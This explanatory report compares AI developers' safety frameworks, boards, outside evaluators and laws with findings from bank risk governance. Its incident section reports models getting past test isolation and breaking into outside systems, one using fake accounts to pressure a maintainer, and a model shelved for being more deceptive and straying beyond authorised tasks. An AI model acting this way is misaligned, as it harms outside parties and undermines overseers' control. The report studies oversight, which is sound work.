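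Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The tests use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the group decides that the model is High, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

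Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold reached if a model replaced all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the speed means an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9).

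Anthropic's policy no longer lists the exact tests and controls for future models, because the company found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, which leaves more to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

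Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for some dangers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
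|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| At a threshold | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Company's own plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Mitigation plans take effect |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal judgement |
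| Outside checks | Tests by third parties when "available and feasible" | Required in some cases | "Where required or appropriate" |

### What boards do

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Banks usually have a similar arrangement.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer does part of the job of a bank's chief risk officer. The officer approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts and receives staff reports of possible violations. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer must both approve it before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must also approve the report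 if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already pose.

The board also approves changes to the policy and receives quarterly updates on reports of possible violations. If a report concerns the officer, staff can take it to a board member. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could challenge a misleading public version. The managers of Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo could keep their boards uninformed partly because few people had all the relevant information.

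The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged that the framework had improved overall. But it called the new governance section "thin" and said the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Exceptions and revisions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic plan for less careful competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

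Anthropic's exception is broader. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

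Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If it were about level with two competitors and one of them had poor safeguards, neither promise would apply. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a delay in other cases, but an outsider could not accuse it of breaking its policy if it released the model without one.

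Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The last one clarified that the research threshold is not met if AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. That is a fair argument, but it means AI could be doing most of the research without meeting that threshold. Anthropic records each change in a public log, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes.

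### What laws and the White House accord require

Some of these documents are now required by law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can help show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which asks for a written framework.

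The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

GovAI notes that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. Under SB 53, a developer therefore writes many of the rules it must follow, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, while its separate *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently.

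OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's name for AI) in September 2026. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described layers of oversight that begin with internal risk reviews and extend to outside auditors, whose reports boards would review independently.

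The accord's first deadline is December 31, 2026. By then, the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the hiring requirement by signing a contract before any auditing has begun.

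These pledges resemble the US rule on bank risk committees, which did not make the banks it covered any safer. European banks on the stricter capital methods also had to satisfy a supervisor that the system worked, which the pledges do not require.

### Grades for frameworks and promises

Several groups have graded frameworks, and their scores are mostly low. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, simply counts what twelve companies' policies include. All twelve describe some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, nine say how often the company will test, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven cover capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test doesn't underestimate them.

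METR's count compares policies without grading them. It has the same limitation as recording whether a bank has a risk committee, because it counts a promise to halt as present whether the promise is firm or full of conditions.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks gave a number for how much risk the company would accept, which banks routinely do in their risk appetite statements.

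The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, grades companies more broadly. In its July 2025 index, independent experts used 33 indicators to assess each company's safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Some of the evidence came from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, reported in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside groups, including METR and the US and British AI safety institutes, had tested its o3 model before release.

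*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on whether they had kept an earlier set of promises, made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Those zeros may understate what companies were doing, because a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero.

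Companies also check their own compliance. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted several lapses, including one set of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. Its later policy provides for a third-party review roughly once a year that focuses "on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

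Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is more informative because it records progress on concrete goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would match everything outsiders found through its reward programme. Anthropic completed it in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the method's findings with the outsiders' on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic set and judged this test itself, but the goal had a deadline and Anthropic could have missed it.

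Nobody has published a test of whether companies with better grades have fewer incidents, and such a test would be weak with so few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had better grades than Google in the July 2025 index, and all three disclosed serious incidents the following year.

### When models left their test environments

OpenAI's incident took place during internal cybersecurity tests, for which the company had reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

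OpenAI did have monitoring, but according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended it. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That overhead helps explain why a company might have monitored selectively before.

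*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic between July 30 and September 9, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also contributed by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

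A fifth case occurred in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations.

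Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

| Incident | Safeguard in place | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation controls; monitoring of the runs judged riskiest | Models got past the isolation; monitoring had gaps |
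| Anthropic's four incidents | A simulated environment | A configuration error; models discounted signs that it was real |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber safeguards off and internet access on | The model acted against real people |

The written frameworks are relevant to these incidents because they require developers to test for dangerous abilities. A realistic test needs a capable model with few restrictions, so testing can be the riskiest moment in a model's development, before any of the safeguards for release apply.

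OpenAI had foreseen part of the problem in its 2025 framework, which warned that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework also required safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI still did not extend its monitoring to every run with tools until after the incident. As at Credit Suisse, someone had documented the risk, but this did not lead to full monitoring in time.

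### What companies held back

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused work in its research systems that let frontier models run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones.

OpenAI then had to apply its strictest rule. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

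The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model. But by August 18, some Astra training and testing was running under OpenAI's strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. The framework does not define the safeguards standard for a Critical model, so outsiders can't judge whether these requirements met it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18 the update was still planned.

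In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release, although it is unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* required the decision or managers made it on other grounds.

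Anthropic delayed training its next model without having failed a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced at the end of November that the company had put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and plans to resume once its filters against misuse improve.

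The delay may have had little effect on the wider risk. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because smaller-scale research and other developers' work continue.

### What outside assessors can see

Developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal models and practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so the public report could not include everything it had learned.

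In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees and compared them to resident bank examiners. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

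Unlike bank examiners, these assessors work by agreement with the companies and can't order them to fix a problem. The value of the arrangement will depend on how often a company uses its right to redact.

Anthropic's policy on reviewing its Risk Reports has another gap. The company must commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. A heavily redacted report on a model below that threshold doesn't require one unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. The terms are otherwise strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, must have incentives to be candid, and can publish their disagreements.

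### Why the incidents and delays don't settle the question

The incidents do not show that frameworks are useless, because all four developers had one and there is no similar developer without one to compare them with. Nobody has published how many tests each company ran or how closely it checked them, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. The companies that disclosed most may also have looked hardest (the detection effect). OpenAI's wider monitoring could well uncover more incidents next year even if its models behave better.

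The frameworks also target much larger harms than these incidents, which fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A framework could be good at preventing a biological attack and still have missed a badly isolated test. But containment and monitoring failed in these incidents, and a developer would also need both in a more dangerous case, so the incidents are some evidence against the safeguards in use at the time.

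The delays are equally hard to interpret. We could credit a framework with stopping GPT-6.1 Astra only if we knew that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model and that the release would have caused harm. A company without a framework might also have held back a model that deceived its testers, since customers would not want it. Anthropic's policy did not require its November delay, as far as the company has said, and explicitly lets the company pause whenever it chooses.

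Decisions that never made the news would be more informative evidence. A developer could publish a list of every model that came near a threshold, with what the framework required, what staff recommended and what the company did. The list would show how often the framework changed a decision and how often managers overruled it, including when nothing went wrong.

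## Which banking findings apply to AI developers

The bank evidence suggests that an AI developer will gain little from a board safety committee set up only because somebody required it. It will probably gain more from good incident records and from outside examiners who can order fixes. Some of these lessons carry over better than others, and nobody can test them on AI developers yet. With ten developers, it would take about nine years of data to detect even a measure that halved serious incidents.

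### The case for copying banks

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has argued for bringing bank-style risk governance to AI. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he made research leads and product managers the first line, risk and legal staff the second, and internal auditors the third. He thought this would expose gaps, such as a danger that two teams each believe the other is handling, and give part-time directors information that doesn't depend on the executives they oversee.

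Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that people applying a safety framework have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, because pausing a model is very expensive. Auditors who report to the board could sit in on the meetings, interview staff and read the documents. From public information, he found no frontier developer with a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. Schuett and his coauthors recommended all three after surveying experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, also calls for board oversight, because executives without it can chase short-term performance and ignore risk.

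Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk in any industry. The closest research covered internal audit alone, such as a survey of audit chiefs at 37 German multinationals. Managers of audited units there perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, but this measures only what managers believed. Schuett counted past scandals as weak evidence against the model and its popularity as weak evidence for it. He warned that results from other industries might not apply to AI companies, which concentrate on research and pose broader risks. He advised companies to ask how to implement the model well instead of whether it works, but answering that question also requires knowing which versions have worked.

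Critics think the larger problem is that developers write their own rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and revise their commitments alone. It also claims that no institution can make a developer delay or withdraw a model, but this has been out of date since August, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict sales.

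In a revised version of their scoring, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the median framework 18% and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause. Several measure their risk against competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because no standard outside audit exists.

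Schuett agrees with much of this. He wrote that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. The disagreement is over how much internal structures are worth before regulation arrives. Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step", but a structure that a company can redesign whenever it likes only weakly constrains it.

### Committees that somebody requires

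The Dodd-Frank mandate did not make banks measurably safer, and the independent board committees planned under the White House accord will probably do no better. The lesson applies beyond banking because any company can meet such a requirement by appointing the right people, regardless of what they learn afterward.

The best reason to doubt that the banking findings on committees apply to AI developers is that banks in 2010 already had audit committees, compliance staff and regular examinations, so one more committee may have added little. Most AI developers document much less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers and found a median of 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. A board that has never questioned a capability test could therefore learn a lot from its first committee.

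Even a good risk committee might leave too much risk in place. Stulz and colleagues argue that a bank's risk committee helps directors reach the level of risk that suits shareholders. At an AI developer, that level is likely to be too high for everyone else. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors, is an attempt to solve this problem. No bank in these studies had a similar body, so the bank evidence doesn't help us judge whether the trust works.

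### Expertise

Risk expertise was associated with fewer bad loans at banks that chose to have a committee, but not at banks that were legally required to have one. The AI equivalent of a risk expert is a director or auditor who can tell whether a capability test was any good. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that outside evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

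The finding probably applies to AI developers only in its modest form, that experts help a board that wants to listen to them. Schuett similarly thought that the value of internal audit depends mainly on the individuals doing it. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he suggested training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

AI experts may also have the wrong loyalties. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked at the companies that build them, and may own stock in those companies or share their optimism. Similarly, Minton and colleagues found that banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2007–2009 crisis and did worse during it. A bank's risk expert can also draw on decades of data on loan losses. Nobody has a comparable record of models getting out of control, so it is less clear what knowledge would make someone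 an expert in AI risk.

### Incident logs and framework grades

At large US banks, the number of past losses predicted future losses far better than the Risk Management Index did. This is probably the most useful banking result for AI. For AI developers, a framework grade corresponds to the index, and a log of incidents and near misses corresponds to the loss record. A log records what happened, whereas Stelling and colleagues warn that the commitments they grade may not match what a company does.

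Curti and Migueis found that nearly all the predictive information in banks' loss counts came from the latest year. A developer's log could therefore become useful within about a year, which is encouraging for an industry that changes fast. They also found that when losses became 1% more frequent at other banks, a bank's own losses were later about 0.6% higher, even after allowing for its own record. One developer's near misses may therefore be a warning to the others.

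A developer's single worst incident is probably a poorer guide to its future failures. Banks tended to lose less from system failures after they had had a large one, perhaps because they had spent money fixing their systems. OpenAI's wider monitoring since the Hugging Face incident could have the same effect.

Past incidents may be a weaker guide to future failures at an AI developer than past losses are at a bank. A bank's hazards change little from year to year, but an AI developer's may change more because a new model can do things the last one couldn't. A developer may have a clean incident log only because its previous model was too weak to cause trouble. There is also less data on AI failures. A typical large bank records dozens of losses a quarter, whereas AI developers disclosed only a handful of serious incidents in all of 2026.

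### Outside examiners

Bank supervisors' open findings about operational risk slightly improved predictions based on loss history. For AI developers, the closest counterpart to bank examiners is the outside evaluators they have let in, such as METR's six staff at Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed the arrangement in September. Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the company, that it is too small at about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among evaluators' needs and says they shouldn't hold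 equity in the company they assess.

The complaint about size is the weakest. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, so a team of six is small but not unreasonably so. METR also reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

The lack of authority is more serious. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the report. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bank ratings are confidential too, but a bank can't choose what its examiners tell the agency that has the power to act. No agency has that kind of routine access to AI developers.

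In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models using more than some amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start by gathering information and spreading good practice, and could later delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

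The bank studies support this proposal better than they support evaluators who work by agreement. Hirtle and colleagues found lower risk at banks that got more attention from supervisors, who had legal powers. The result may not transfer, mainly because AI supervisors would have no tested list of warning signs, whereas bank examiners know what a bad loan looks like. Wills also concedes that supervisors can become too deferential to companies that pay much better than the government, and that holding company secrets could attract hackers. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information in either.

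### Putting a price on risk

European banks that had to hold capital against operational losses later lost much less than similar US banks. Among US banks, higher capital was also linked to lower losses, but the difference was smaller. Curti and Migueis estimate that a bank with a capital ratio one percentage point higher had losses about 2% to 3% lower in the next quarter. They think higher capital is a sign of a less risky bank, which would explain the link even if the capital itself did not reduce losses.

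*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an AI version of the post-2008 bank rules, combining safety buffers with a reporting channel. Whoever finds a danger would tell a coordinator, who would alert those able to defend against it. Fines, liability and compulsory insurance would also make risk expensive. California's law already allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but that is a small sum for the largest companies.

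This banking finding is the hardest to transfer, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so even perfect liability would make it bear only a tenth of the risk it creates. Banks can also estimate from loss records how large the buffer should be, while developers would largely have to guess.

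The price may not have been what worked in Europe, since Conlon and colleagues credited the supervisors' check on how banks managed risk. Such a check would be easier to copy than the price. *From Principles to Rules* suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

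### How AI developers differ from banks

Five differences affect how useful governance is likely to be and how easily anyone could tell.

| Difference | Why governance could matter more | Why it could matter less, or be harder to judge |
|---|---|---|
| There are few frontier developers | A supervisor could afford a permanent team for each | Too few companies to show what works |
| Products change within months | A company's habits outlast any one model | Written tests and thresholds go out of date |
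| The worst feared outcomes have no record | Companies can't wait to learn from accidents | No losses to check forecasts against |
| Harm falls mainly on outsiders | Outside rules have more to correct | A board that serves shareholders will accept too much risk |
| No supervisor has routine inspection rights | Internal checks are often the only ones | Nobody can insist on a fix |

Fast-changing products strengthen the case for governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A rule written for one model can be obsolete within a year, but the company that trained it will still have the same managers, monitoring and ways of handling bad news. Banking law already works this way, since examiners supervise the bank and don't license each loan.

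The harm to outsiders probably matters most. Bank shareholders also pass some losses on to others, but they usually lose their own money first. If an AI developer's model harmed thousands of people, most of the damage could fall on people with no stake in the company and no vote on its board. That is a reason to rely less on an ordinary board committee, however well it works, and more on supervision.

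### Why a test would take nine years

Suppose that five of ten developers adopt a new safety measure. Developers each average one serious incident a year without it and one every two years with it. After T years, the five without the measure will have had about 5T incidents and the other five about 2.5T, a difference of 2.5T.

Chance blurs that difference. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the variance of each group's count equals its expected value. The variance of the difference is therefore 5T + 2.5T = 7.5T, and its standard error is √(7.5T). To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of seeing one that large (80% "power"), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total:

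2.5T = 2.8 × √(7.5T)

T = 2.8² × 7.5 ÷ 2.5² ≈ 9.4 years

By then the researchers would expect 47 incidents in one group and about 24 in the other. The same method gives the time needed for other outcomes, still with five developers in each group.

| What researchers count | Yearly rate per developer without the measure | With it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, halved | 1 | 0.5 | 9.4 years |
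| Serious incidents, cut by a fifth | 1 | 0.8 | 71 years |
| Near misses, halved | 10 | 5 | 11 months |
| Near misses, cut by a fifth | 10 | 8 | 7 years |
| Catastrophes, halved | 0.01 | 0.005 | 941 years |

Researchers can test a safety measure faster by counting near misses, which are more common than disasters. With ten times as many events, the test takes a tenth of the time. This works only if the measure reduces disasters as well as near misses. At banks, the number of losses, most of them small, did predict very bad quarters. At AI developers, a better-isolated test environment might prevent many accidental slips but do nothing about a model that hides what it is doing.

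Near misses are also easier to overlook than disasters, so the detection effect is a bigger problem for them. If a measure halves near misses but doubles the share that developers notice, the recorded number won't change and the measure will look useless.

The arithmetic also treats the developers as identical, so even nine years is optimistic. Suppose their true incident rates differ, with a standard deviation of half the average, because some run many more risky tests than others. With only five developers in each group, chance in which developers adopt the measure gives the difference between the groups a standard error of about 0.25 incidents a year, however long the study lasts. The true difference of 0.5 is only two standard errors, and the test needs 2.8. Counting near misses can't solve this problem, because near-miss rates would vary between developers too.

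Comparing each developer with its own past would control for lasting differences between companies. But models become more capable every few months, so incidents may rise whatever a company does. The best design would have developers adopt a governance measure at different times, so that those that have not yet adopted it can serve as a comparison group.

### What developers would need to record

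A test would require every developer to count the same things. Banks had different thresholds for recording a loss, so Curti and Migueis discarded losses below $20,000, the highest threshold any of the banks used. AI developers have no common definition of an incident. A workable one might cover any case in which a model acts on a system it had no permission to use, and grade the harm separately. A near miss would be any such action that a safeguard stopped or that harmed nobody.

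Developers would also have to report how much they tested. If one has four incidents in a million test runs and another has two in 100,000, the second has five times the incident rate despite having fewer incidents.

Each record should give the dates when the event happened and when it was discovered, raised as a problem, and fixed. Credit Suisse knew about its Archegos exposure for months, and a count of open problems wouldn't show that delay. With dates, researchers could check whether developers that close problems quickly have fewer incidents the following year. In July, METR outlined which questions an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and what access it might need. If investigators all followed such a list, researchers could compare their reports.

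Embedded evaluators could help measure how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 40 incidents, outside evaluators searching independently find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The company found 20 of the evaluators' 30, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of all incidents and that the true total is near 60. The estimated total will be too low if some incidents are easy for everyone to find. Even so, if a developer's recorded incidents rose while its estimated catch rate stayed the same, it would probably be having more incidents, not just detecting a larger share of them.

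Someone also has to check the logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the main choices, including how much technical information auditors should see, who should employ them and how often they should report. Developers reluctant to publish their logs could give them to a body that releases only combined figures, as banks do through the industry association ORX.

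Randomising the order in which every company gets a measure is easier than denying it to some of them, so a trial may be feasible even though Schuett thought randomised trials of a company's organisation were not. The signatories of the White House accord could draw lots for which three get embedded assessors in January and which three in July. Six months is too short to learn much from serious incidents, but it might be enough to learn from near misses if they are common and the effect is large.

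Developers could run better trials by comparing their own research teams. Ten developers with 20 teams each would provide 200 teams to compare instead of ten companies. Each developer could randomly choose which teams get closer monitoring or an internal audit first, then compare their near misses with those of the teams still waiting. Because teams share staff and tools, some of the benefit would spread to the waiting teams, making the monitoring or audit look less effective than it is. These trials would test practices within research teams but not boards, because each company has only one board.
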